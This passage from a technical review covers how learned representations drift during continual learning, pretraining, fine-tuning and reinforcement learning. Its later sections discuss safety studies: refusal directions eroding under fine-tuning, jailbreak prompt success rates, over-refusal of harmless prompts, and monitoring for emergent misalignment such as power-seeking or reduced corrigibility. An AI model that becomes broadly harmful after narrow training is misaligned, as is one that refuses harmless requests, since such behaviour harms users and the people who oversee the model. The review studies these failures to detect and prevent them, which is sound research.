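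It is unclear whether a linear map is flexible enough to correct for drift in the class centers. Gomez-Villa and colleagues got their best results with one, but Xu and Krawczyk found that, in their method, replacing a small two-layer network with a linear map lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.5 points with ten tasks and 4.2 points with twenty. They take this as a sign that different parts of the feature space drift differently, in which case no single rotation or linear map could update every center correctly. However, their two-layer network has 264,256 parameters and the linear map has 4,096, and they note that a comparison with equal numbers of parameters is still missing.

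BiCyc learns two maps while the network trains, one from old activations to new ones and one from new to old. A penalty makes the maps approximately inverse, so an activation mapped to the other space and back returns to roughly where it started. BiCyc corrects for the drift and also reduces it, because training penalizes the network for producing new activations from which the new-to-old map can't recover the old ones.

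### Maintained and true centers after ten tasks

Xu and Krawczyk also made the most direct check of how well such corrections work. After the tenth CIFAR-100 task, they froze the network and passed all the images of the 90 old classes through it to get the true centers. They then measured the straight-line distance from each true center to the corresponding centers that LDC, BiCyc and AdaGauss had maintained through all the updates. AdaGauss is a 2024 method that uses a learned map to update each class's spread along with its center. BiCyc's centers were closest to the true ones on average, and its distances were more tightly bunched at small values.

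The remaining error may still be too large. The distances are in raw units, without the gap between neighboring classes for comparison, so we can use them to rank the three methods but not to determine whether a typical center has crossed the half-gap threshold. Xu and Krawczyk derive a similar condition for their classifier. Its choice between two classes stays the same if the errors in the carried centers and spreads are small compared with the difference between those classes' scores for the image. The derivation doesn't establish whether real classes meet this condition.

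Accuracy is an indirect measure of how stable class centers are. The table lists the final CIFAR-100 accuracy that Xu and Krawczyk report for networks trained from scratch, averaged over five runs.

| Method | What happens to old centers | Accuracy, 10 tasks | Accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | Shift by the movement of nearby current images | 40.6% | 32.3% |
| ADC | Shift by the movement of altered images | 46.5% | 35.1% |
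| LDC | Learned map | 45.4% | 35.5% |
| AdaGauss | Learned map for centers and spreads | 46.8% | 37.9% |
| DPCR | Estimated shift, then a recomputed classifier | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| BiCyc | Two learned maps, for centers and spreads | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| FeTrIL | No drift: network frozen after the first task | 34.9% | 23.3% |
| FeCAM | No drift: network frozen after the first task | 32.4% | 21.1% |

BiCyc's lead over DPCR with ten tasks is within the variation between runs. The methods also differ in more than their centers. For example, AdaGauss and BiCyc use the spread of each class when they classify, while LDC uses only the center.

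Xu and Krawczyk also report forgetting, the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. With ten tasks, forgetting was 34.8 points for SDC, 21.7 for LDC, 16.7 for AdaGauss and 13.5 for BiCyc. Some of this drop would occur even with perfect centers, because the classifier chooses among 10 classes after the first task and among 100 after the last.

Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, split the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs, into 10, 20 and 40 tasks. LDC's final accuracy fell from 34.2% to 24.9% and then to 15.3% as the number of tasks grew. FeCAM's fell from 30.9% to 24.9% and then to 11.4%, even though its centers can't drift, so long sequences are evidently hard for other reasons too. With 40 tasks, for example, the first contains only five classes, so the network initially learns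 little that helps with the other 195. Errors in LDC's centers may also accumulate with more updates, but we can't separate the causes from these accuracies alone.

### Neural collapse

Drift would be easier to predict if training always arranged the classes in the same way, and it nearly does when an image classifier keeps training after it already classifies practically every training image correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 models of three designs on seven data sets past this point. They found a common pattern, which they named neural collapse, in the last layer before the output.

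As training continues, the activations of each class gather around the class center until they almost coincide with it. The centers approach equal distances from their overall average and equal angles around it. The output layer's weights line up with the centers, and the network comes to assign each input to the class whose center is nearest to the input's activations.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Let $u_1, \dots, u_K$ be the directions from the overall mean to the $K$ class centers, each scaled to length one. They add up to zero, because the vectors are equally long and start from the mean. If every pair has the same cosine $q$, then

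$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The angle between any two class centers, measured from the mean of all the centers, is 180 degrees with two classes, 120 degrees with three, about 96 degrees (a cosine of −0.11) with ten, and 90.6 degrees with 100.

Because the angle between class centers depends on the number of classes $K$, adding a class shifts all the other centers relative to the mean. For example, two classes with centers at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have their mean at (0, 0). Adding a third center at (0, 1.73) forms an equilateral triangle and moves the mean to (0, 0.58). Relative to the new mean, the direction of each old center turns by 30 degrees, and the angle between the two shrinks from 180 to 120 degrees.

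Yet neither old center has moved in raw coordinates. Old centers can stay fixed for any number of classes if the space has a spare dimension, because a new center can always be placed at an equal distance from all the old ones. Neural collapse therefore doesn't force a stored anchor to become outdated. Cosines measured after subtracting the mean of the class centers would still show a rotation here, unless the means used before and after the new class is added cover the same classes.

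Real continual training need not add classes so neatly. Papyan and colleagues trained on all classes at once, with the same number of images for each. When only new classes are present, the training loss rewards separating those classes, and only distillation limits where the old centers can end up.

The pattern also has limits in ordinary training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that it can fail on test images even when it holds on training images. In several of the paper's settings, networks with more collapse on training images did worse on new images or new tasks. A later survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), lists network size, the loss and the course of optimization among the conditions that affect collapse. Avidan and colleagues found wide scatter around ImageNet class centers, which is far from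 collapse. Complete collapse erases the differences within a class, including any between subclasses that developers may later want to split.

### Freezing the network

Freezing the layers that produce a class center is the surest way to keep it in place. With fixed weights, the same images always give the same activations, so a center recomputed from those images matches the stored one. Developers can still add a class by using the average activation of its examples as its center.

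The drawback of freezing layers is that they learn no new features. If two new bird species differ only in a detail that the frozen layers don't encode, their clusters overlap, and no choice of centers separates them. A household assistant with frozen layers would keep its "pet" anchor unchanged, but it might place robot dogs among living ones.

How well a frozen network handles new classes depends on what it learned before the freeze. In the CIFAR-100 table, the two frozen methods do worse than every method that keeps training, because features learned from the first ten classes are a poor basis for the other 90. A pretrained network is a much better candidate for freezing. In the 2020 bird experiments, Yu and colleagues got 52.1% from an ImageNet network that they never trained on birds. That beat fine-tuning with uncorrected centers (37.4%) and came close to their best combination of restrained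 training and drift correction (56.4%).

In Xu and Krawczyk's 2026 tests on the same bird photographs, again with a pretrained start, freezing did better relative to correcting the centers when there were more updates. With ten tasks, frozen FeCAM reached 40.2%, and SDC, ADC, LDC and BiCyc all beat it, with 47.5% to 53.7%. With twenty tasks, FeCAM fell four points to 36.2%, SDC and LDC fell more than 20 points to about 28%, and ADC fell to 35.4%. Of the four correction methods, only BiCyc, at 43.7%, still beat FeCAM. The figures depend heavily on the set-up, since Goswami and colleagues had measured 51.8% for FeCAM on the birds with ten tasks. In their tests, too, FeCAM beat uncorrected centers (38.5%) and lost to the best correction (58.0%).

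A broader pretrained network should make freezing cheaper still, as the high ImageNet accuracy that Avidan and colleagues got from an unmodified DINOv3 suggests.

A middle course is to keep training a pretrained network at a very low learning rate. According to Xu and Krawczyk, this keeps drift small and reduces the benefit of an elaborate correction. With ten tasks on the bird dataset, forgetting was 11.3 points for BiCyc and 10.9 for the much simpler SDC. But on CIFAR-100, where the networks started from scratch, SDC forgot more than twice as much as BiCyc.

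## Concept directions during pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge mix of text, rather than learning a list of classes one after another. Concepts such as harm or anger form as a by-product. Some developers publish checkpoints from pretraining, so researchers can follow a concept from the random initial weights to the finished model.

### Harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 7B

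In 2026, researchers published an exploratory forum post about harmfulness in Olmo 3 7B, an open language model. They used 39 checkpoints: 28 from the main stage of pretraining, seven from two shorter stages that follow it, the finished base model, and three versions from post-training. Post-training is the rounds of fine-tuning that turn a base model into an assistant.

The researchers studied seven kinds of harmful prompts: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each kind, they averaged the layer-15 activations of 1,000 prompts and subtracted the center of a set of harmless requests. They also computed a general harm direction from all seven kinds.

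The directions changed in three phases: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining and the base model, and the three post-training versions. They were similar within each phase, but their cosine similarity dropped between phases. The largest single change came with supervised fine-tuning, the first round of post-training, in which the model learns from example dialogues.

The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at the start and 100,000 steps apart later, so gradual change over a long gap can look like a sudden jump. The researchers note that the boundaries within pretraining fall inside runs of evenly spaced checkpoints, so uneven spacing is less likely to explain them. They can't rule it out for supervised fine-tuning, because they don't know how many steps separate the fine-tuned model from the base model.

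The relations among the subcategories settled much sooner. The cosine between each subcategory and general harm changed sharply in roughly the first 1,000 steps, then stayed nearly flat. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to general harm, discrimination was farther away, and privacy violation was the farthest. Supervised fine-tuning brought privacy violation and hate speech somewhat closer. Comparisons of the seven directions with one another at six checkpoints showed that most of the rearrangement happened before step 100,000.

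### High accuracy in an untrained network

AUROC measures how well each direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher along the direction than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At step 0, before any training, the directions already scored close to 1.

This is possible because a random network still gives different words different activations. If harmful prompts often contain "kill" or "steal" and harmless ones rarely do, the two groups' activations have different centers, and the direction between them reflects the difference in vocabulary. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in other words, early scores for some subcategories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Violence and privacy violation still scored near the maximum, presumably because some cues remained after the rewriting.

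A stricter test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. The untrained network scored near chance, and the score rose during training, roughly as expected. When the harmless versions also had a different sentence structure, early scores were high again, so the directions could separate prompts by structure as well as by vocabulary. A high score therefore doesn't show that a "pet" direction represents pets unless the test examples and the comparison group differ only in whether they involve pets.

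In another of the group's results, directions from about step 80,000 onward still separated the original kinds of prompts in later pretraining and after post-training, while directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 got much worse after post-training. The same caution applies here, because an old direction can keep a high AUROC even if the concept's direction has turned a long way. Suppose two groups lie six standard deviations apart along the current direction, with equal spread in every direction. Along an old direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the current one, they are still three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

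### When a direction can steer the model

Steering is a more demanding test, in which researchers add a concept direction to a model's activations as it generates text and check whether the output changes accordingly. The Olmo researchers took directions from six checkpoints and added them to the final assistant's activations. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions.

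The earliest directions made the answers incoherent, and rescaling them didn't give reliable control over refusals. Directions from around step 100,000 onward had the expected effects, but these were modest. Post-training directions worked much better, and adding even a small amount of one could raise the refusal rate sharply. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only slightly, perhaps because harmfulness is only one reason the model refuses.

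An early direction could fail because the concept hasn't formed yet or because later training has moved it. She, Li and colleagues (2025) help separate these explanations in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* by steering each checkpoint with a direction computed from that checkpoint. Their main model was CrystalCoder, with a checkpoint every 15,000 steps. Before steering, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogues so that it could follow instructions. They then had ChatGPT rate the emotion in its answers.

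Adding the anger direction had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and their effects were still weak at the end. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before the researchers could steer it toward anger. Drift can't explain the early steering failures, since each direction was tested on the same checkpoint it came from.

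She and colleagues also found that an emotion's direction changed abruptly near the point where steering began to work, and that the directions of emotions that became steerable earlier tended to change earlier. This suggests that different concepts develop at different times, though the method could exaggerate how abrupt the changes are. The researchers used the first principal component of the differences between paired examples, the direction in which those differences vary most, instead of subtracting two centers. If anger overtakes some unrelated property as the largest source of variation, the first component can switch from that property's direction to anger's even though neither direction has changed.

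### How much a rotation recovers

In the Olmo data, the directions turned while the angles between them stayed fairly constant. A rotation of the whole space would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't fit one. McCann fitted a rotation for Pythia-70m at layer 3, between step 3,000 and the final step, 143,000.

The test used a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. Its encoder estimates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the activation. If $a$ is an activation, $\hat a$ its reconstruction and $\bar a$ the average activation, the explained variance is

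$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a - \bar a \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The dictionary scored 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained for and −0.86 on the other. After McCann fitted a rotation and applied it to the activations, the score rose to 0.73, recovering about 90% of the lost score. The unexplained share of the variance was still about three times as large as on the original checkpoint (0.27 against 0.09). Since the fit also subtracts each checkpoint's average activation, some of the improvement may come from removing a shared shift.

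McCann measured the size of the rotation $R$ by its distance from the identity matrix, which leaves every vector in place. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr} R$$

and $\operatorname{tr}(R)/d$ is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy. The measured distance was 16.81 in 512 dimensions, which gives an average cosine of 0.72, or a turn of about 44 degrees. A random rotation would typically turn a direction by about 90 degrees.

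The 44 degrees may overstate how far the concepts turned, because the data barely constrain the fitted rotation in dimensions where the activations hardly vary. A tiny model that McCann trained to match brackets shows the problem. At its input layer, the fitted rotation between two checkpoints was almost as large as a random one (a distance of 10.4 against 11.3). Yet the old dictionary explained at least 90% of the variance there without any correction, which would be very unlikely if the directions in which the activations vary most had turned that far.

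A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that every concept is back in place. In the bracket model, dictionaries also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. The score mostly reflects high-variance directions, so a rare concept such as "robot pet" could be badly misplaced without lowering it much. McCann did check individual features between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. A rotation restored most of the reconstruction, but the correlation between a feature's strength in one copy and in the other averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

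The rotation also does not undo any rearrangement of the concepts. McCann's forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, calls the Pythia checkpoint comparison "the most dubious part of the experiment" because it covers only one layer of one model at one pair of checkpoints.

### Following individual features

A dictionary trained on one checkpoint may be a poor guide to another, but dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared across seeds. If a "dog" feature appears in an early checkpoint's dictionary and has no match in a later one, the cause may be the dictionary training rather than a change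 in the model.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For an input $x$ with activation $a^\theta(x)$ at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{\text{enc}}^\theta\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^\theta f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^\theta$$

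The function $\sigma$ sets most feature strengths to zero. For each input, a feature has one underlying strength shared by all checkpoints. Its direction is specific to each checkpoint and is given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}^\theta$. Comparing these columns across checkpoints shows how far the feature's direction has rotated, and a column near zero means the feature is absent at that checkpoint.

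In Pythia-160M, the directions of most features changed drastically around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Their directions before and after this change were nearly perpendicular. They then changed more gradually, and their final directions still clearly resembled those from just after the drastic change. McCann's comparison starts at step 3,000, so it covers only this slower phase.

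Most features that formed during training also lasted, appearing in more than 60% of the checkpoints. This figure understates how long they lasted, because Ge and colleagues sampled early training densely. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would appear in only about two thirds of the checkpoints.

Crosscoders are less suited to detecting a change in a concept's membership. Because a feature's strength is shared across checkpoints, the method assumes the feature responds to roughly the same inputs throughout training. If "pet" came to include robots halfway through training, the crosscoder might represent the old and new concepts as two features, one fading and the other emerging.

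*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measured how much individual features in Pythia-1B contributed to subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the teachers", at checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. For a feature that detects plural nouns for people, the total effect was split 2%, 68% and 30% across the three checkpoints. For one that detects "man", the split was 52%, 1% and 46%. Individual features can evidently gain and lose importance at different points in training.

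They also found that accuracy in OLMo-1B mostly levelled off at about 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Stable test scores are therefore weak evidence that a stored anchor is still in the right place.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitive the next-token loss is to changes along the directions of 12 linguistic concepts, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. It compared these directions with random directions and a shuffled-label control. Sensitivity peaked early and then fell for both broad noun classes and word frequency, but for word frequency it rose again late in training. These results suggest that the training pressure on different concepts varies over time, though high sensitivity doesn't mean that a direction is moving.

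### How much of the change all concepts share

In the Olmo study, the largest movements of the category centers between neighboring checkpoints came at the same few points for all seven harmful subcategories and for the harmless prompts. A shared shift can't be the whole explanation, because it would have left the directions unchanged. A shared rotation could fully explain the changes, and the Pythia test and the common turning point at step 1,000 make that plausible.

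However, the similar histories of the seven directions are weaker evidence than they look, because all seven were computed by subtracting nearly the same harmless center. The directions therefore share a component common to all harmful prompts. If that component is large, it inflates their cosines just as a nonzero mean activation does, and everything that distinguishes hate speech from violence could change while the cosines stayed high. Subtracting the average of the seven directions at each checkpoint would remove the shared component and reveal any such change.

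After the first few thousand steps, most of the movement in these models is probably shared, at least when measured by variance. Choosing between living and robot pets depends on the smaller part that differs between kinds of pet, and there is much less evidence about that part. A direct test would fit a rotation on ordinary text, use it to map each category's old center into the new checkpoint, and divide the remaining error by the distance to the nearest other center. Neither the Olmo nor the Pythia study reports that ratio.

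## Concept directions after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In the Olmo study, the harm directions changed more at supervised fine-tuning than at any other point, even though fine-tuning starts from a model whose concepts have already formed and usually takes far fewer steps than pretraining. In other experiments, the change from fine-tuning ranges from a fraction of a degree to more than 40 degrees, depending on the model, the data and the training objective.

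Many assistants also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely.

### Concept axes in three training runs

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, followed concepts through one run of pretraining and two of reinforcement learning. They represent each concept by an axis. To compute it, they scale the activation of every example to length one, average the results, and scale the average to length one again:

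$$a = \frac{\sum_i \hat x_i}{\lVert \sum_i \hat x_i \rVert}, \qquad \hat x_i = \frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert}$$

The axis points from the origin toward the concept's center, so it is different from a concept direction, which runs between two centers. Its drift is the cosine distance between the old and new axes:

$$\Delta a = 1 - \cos(a_{\text{old}}, a_{\text{new}})$$

A drift of 0 means the axis has not moved, and a drift of 1 means it has turned 90 degrees. Tang and colleagues also record the concept's span, the cosine distance from the axis to the farthest example.

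To study pretraining, they trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, from random weights. They followed 1,000 visual concepts, such as "zebra" and "coffee", using 50 images for each concept's axis. They measured drift from epoch 10 because a random network has no meaningful concept axes. By the end of training, the axes had turned at all five layers they examined. At the last of these layers, the plotted concepts had drifted by 0.65 to 0.87, or about 70 to 83 degrees. The drift was widespread. Summed over the five layers, the 20 most stable concepts drifted only about 20% less than the 20 that moved most.

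The second run started from Qwen2-VL, a finished model that answers questions about pictures. Tang and colleagues trained it for 200 steps with LoRA and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Nearly all the axis drift was in the last layer, where it reached about 0.026, or 13 degrees.

Sampling noise probably explains no more than a third of this drift. When Tang and colleagues computed two axes for the same concept from separate sets of images, the average cosine distance between them in this part of the model was 0.0176 with 25 images per set and 0.0044 with 100. With 50 images it should be about 0.009, a third of the measured drift. If the researchers used the same images at every checkpoint, as seems likely, the noise is smaller still.

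Whether 13 degrees is a large drift depends on how far away the neighboring concepts are. Two unit vectors with cosine distance $\Delta$ are $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ apart, so the half-gap threshold for stored anchors becomes a quarter of the gap in cosine distance. With a drift of 0.026, a stored axis is guaranteed to stay nearest to its own concept only if every rival axis was more than 0.104 away.

The visual concepts in this model probably don't meet that condition, because Tang and colleagues could barely separate them. They tested the region they had fitted to each concept on equal numbers of images with and without that concept. On average, only 50.7% of the images inside the region showed the concept, where 50% is chance. The region covered 94.7% of new images with the concept, so it must also have covered about 92% of those without it. Part of the overlap comes from the method, because the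 farthest example sets the region's boundary, so one unusual image can greatly enlarge it.

The axes may therefore mostly reflect the mean activation that all images share, which Tang and colleagues don't subtract. If that mean is perpendicular to the part specific to a concept and six times as long, the specific part could turn by 90 degrees while the axis drifted by only 0.027. The drift could also come entirely from the shared mean turning, which would make all concepts drift by similar amounts. The plotted concepts' drifts were fairly similar, from 0.018 to 0.033. The PPO result is decent evidence that the last layer changed, but weak evidence about any particular concept.

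### Sparse changes under GRPO

The third run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same question against one another. Tang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 grade-school math problems for 750 steps, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for the right format. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. The researchers tracked 18 concepts built from words in the problems, such as "addition", "dollar" and "minute".

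The axes hardly moved. Their average drift was below 0.000007 (about a fifth of a degree) at each of the five layers. Since this is an average over 18 concepts, no single concept can have drifted by more than 0.00013 (just under one degree).

At the last layer, 7 of the 18 concept spans changed by more than 0.005. The span of "minute" changed the most, shrinking from 0.711 to 0.594. Tang and colleagues interpret these changes as reinforcement learning sharpening particular concepts. But each span depends on the single farthest of 50 examples. In a separate test by the same group, ignoring the farthest 5% of examples reduced the average span by 17% to 29%. The span of "minute" shrank by 16%, so a few outliers moving inward could account for the whole change.

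Both reinforcement learning runs changed the last layer most clearly, though under GRPO the concept for people also changed at intermediate layers, mainly in the lengths of its activations. An earlier layer may therefore be a better place to store an anchor, provided it separates the concept from its neighbors. Concepts based on words were easier to separate in earlier layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in several image encoders separation rose sharply toward the last layer.

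These two runs are not enough to conclude that GRPO moves concepts less than PPO, because they differed in their models, tasks, concepts and amount of training, and the GRPO run improved accuracy only slightly. Tang and colleagues treat the patterns as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Restraining the refusal direction

Researchers have studied the refusal direction much more closely, because fine-tuning on harmless data often makes assistants more willing to answer harmful requests. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether drift in this direction is one of the causes.

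During LoRA fine-tuning on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues, the refusal direction drifted steadily away from its original position in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The direction was recomputed at several checkpoints as the difference in means between malicious and benign prompts. In all three models, it drifted most sharply during the first of ten passes through the data. Drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but still strong in the deepest ones.

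Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the training loss. Let $r^{(l)}$ be the original refusal direction at layer $l$, scaled to length one, and let $x_j^{(l)}$ be the activation at the $j$-th token of a training answer. The projection

$$z_j^{(l)} = r^{(l)} \cdot x_j^{(l)}$$

is the activation's position along the refusal direction. Before training, the developers record this position for every token in the training answers. During training, they penalize any change in it:

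$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_l \sum_j \left| z_{j,\text{new}}^{(l)} - z_{j,\text{old}}^{(l)} \right|\right]$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training examples, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a light penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2), the models learned the reasoning task about as well as without it and became somewhat safer. A strong penalty ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) throughout training made them safer still, but they lost some of the gain in reasoning. To avoid this loss, Du and colleagues applied the strong penalty only during an initial warm-up and then trained without a penalty. The warm-up adds about four passes through the data for the Llama models and about 16 for Qwen2, on top of the usual ten.

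The first figure in each table cell is the average success rate across six sets of harmful prompts, most designed to get around refusals. The second is accuracy on new reasoning problems.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
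| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty, then none | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Strong penalty, then none, with 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The safety examples explain only part of the improvement in the last row. Adding them to ordinary fine-tuning, without a penalty, lowered the success rate for Llama 2 only to 35.3%.

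ProCon also reduced the drift of the refusal direction in all three models, and Du and colleagues conclude that drift is a key cause of the loss of safety. The experiment doesn't isolate drift as the cause, because the penalty holds activations in place along the old direction but doesn't directly stop the direction from turning. Suppose training moves the center of harmful prompts by a vector $u$ perpendicular to the old direction $v$ and of equal length. No position along $v$ has changed, so the penalty is zero, but the new direction is $v + u$, 45 degrees from the old one.

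Conversely, if training shifts every activation by the same amount along $v$, the penalty grows but the direction between the two centers stays the same. ProCon might therefore work by preventing such shifts, and reduce how much the direction turns as a side effect.

### A preserved direction with harmful answers

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that the models with the best preserved refusal directions did not give the fewest harmful answers, so keeping the direction in place is not enough for safety.

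The researchers trained two assistants, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three tasks in succession: code completion, German-language summarization and science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own LoRA adapter, which they merged into the weights before the next task. In some versions, they mixed in 500 safety examples: 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers.

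There are two ways to train on these examples. In supervised replay, the model learns to produce the supplied answers. In logit distillation, it learns to match the original model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$ is the cross-entropy on the supplied answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}}$ is the mean squared difference between the new and original logits. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four versions of training.

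After the last task, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, at layer 16 of Mistral and layer 12 of Llama. They measured harmful compliance as the share of 240 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to an automated judge. They measured over-refusal as the share of prompts the model refused on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table gives averages over three task orders.

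| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
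| Llama, logit distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the tasks alone and supervised replay turned Mistral's refusal direction by similar angles, about 43 and 44 degrees. But the model trained on the tasks alone answered more than two thirds of the harmful requests, while the model trained with replay answered almost none. Logit distillation and the combined method both preserved the direction well, with cosines of 0.976 and 0.960, but harmful compliance was 46.7% with logit distillation and 7.1% with the combined method.

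Logit distillation mostly reproduced the original model's behavior, including its faults. Mistral still complied with about half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless but suspicious ones. Whether it is good to stay close to the original model therefore depends on how that model behaved.

Supervised replay made the models safer but also made them refuse many more harmless requests. On Llama, this increase is easier to see on XSTest, where the original model refused 4.8% of harmless requests. It refused 24.9% after supervised replay, 4.5% after distillation and 10.5% after both. Accuracy on the three tasks was similar for all versions, so checking only task accuracy would miss the difference. In two Mistral runs, a safety set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts reduced over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance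 by 1 to 6 points.

The contrast between supervised replay and distillation persisted when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, gave a similar result on a single task order, though it rarely complied with harmful requests to begin with. The researchers used fixed prompts, so the low compliance rates don't show how the models would respond to someone who adapts the attack. They also measured the direction at only one layer per model, so a direction that turned at that layer might have changed less at others.

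### Why the direction isn't enough

The direction between harmful and harmless prompts is only part of what leads a model to refuse. Refusal also depends on where a prompt falls along that direction and what later layers do with that position.

In a simplified example, harmful prompts center on 2 along the refusal direction, harmless prompts center on 0, and the model refuses any prompt above 1. Fine-tuning shifts every activation down by 1.5, which moves the centers to 0.5 and −1.5 but leaves the direction between them unchanged. The harmful center is now below the threshold, so the model answers most harmful prompts. The same failure would occur if the activations did not change and later layers raised the threshold to 3.

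A concept direction can also rotate far enough to lower its cosine similarity with the original direction without changing any of the model's answers. This happens if fine-tuning rotates the activations at one layer and adjusts the later layers to match.

Training may also change what a model's refusals depend on. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Llama's refusals depended much less on the measured direction after supervised replay than after distillation. Another direction or layer may have taken over part of that direction's role.

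A stable "pet" prototype would therefore not show that a household assistant still protects pets, because the prototype could stay where it was while later layers stopped using it. The developers would have to test the behavior separately, for example by giving the assistant situations in which a pet is in danger. The prototype can at most help determine which things the protection is meant to cover.

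### Drift that many traits share

When fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, some of the movement in its internal representations may have little to do with that change. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow data. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may start to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations.

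The researchers computed seven concept directions in each original model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They kept these directions fixed. During fine-tuning, they passed 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and averaged the activations. If $\bar h$ is this average and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, the drift along the trait is

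$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot d_t$$

Each of these seven numbers is the change in the average activation divided by that activation's original length, so that models can be compared. They don't measure whether the trait directions rotated.

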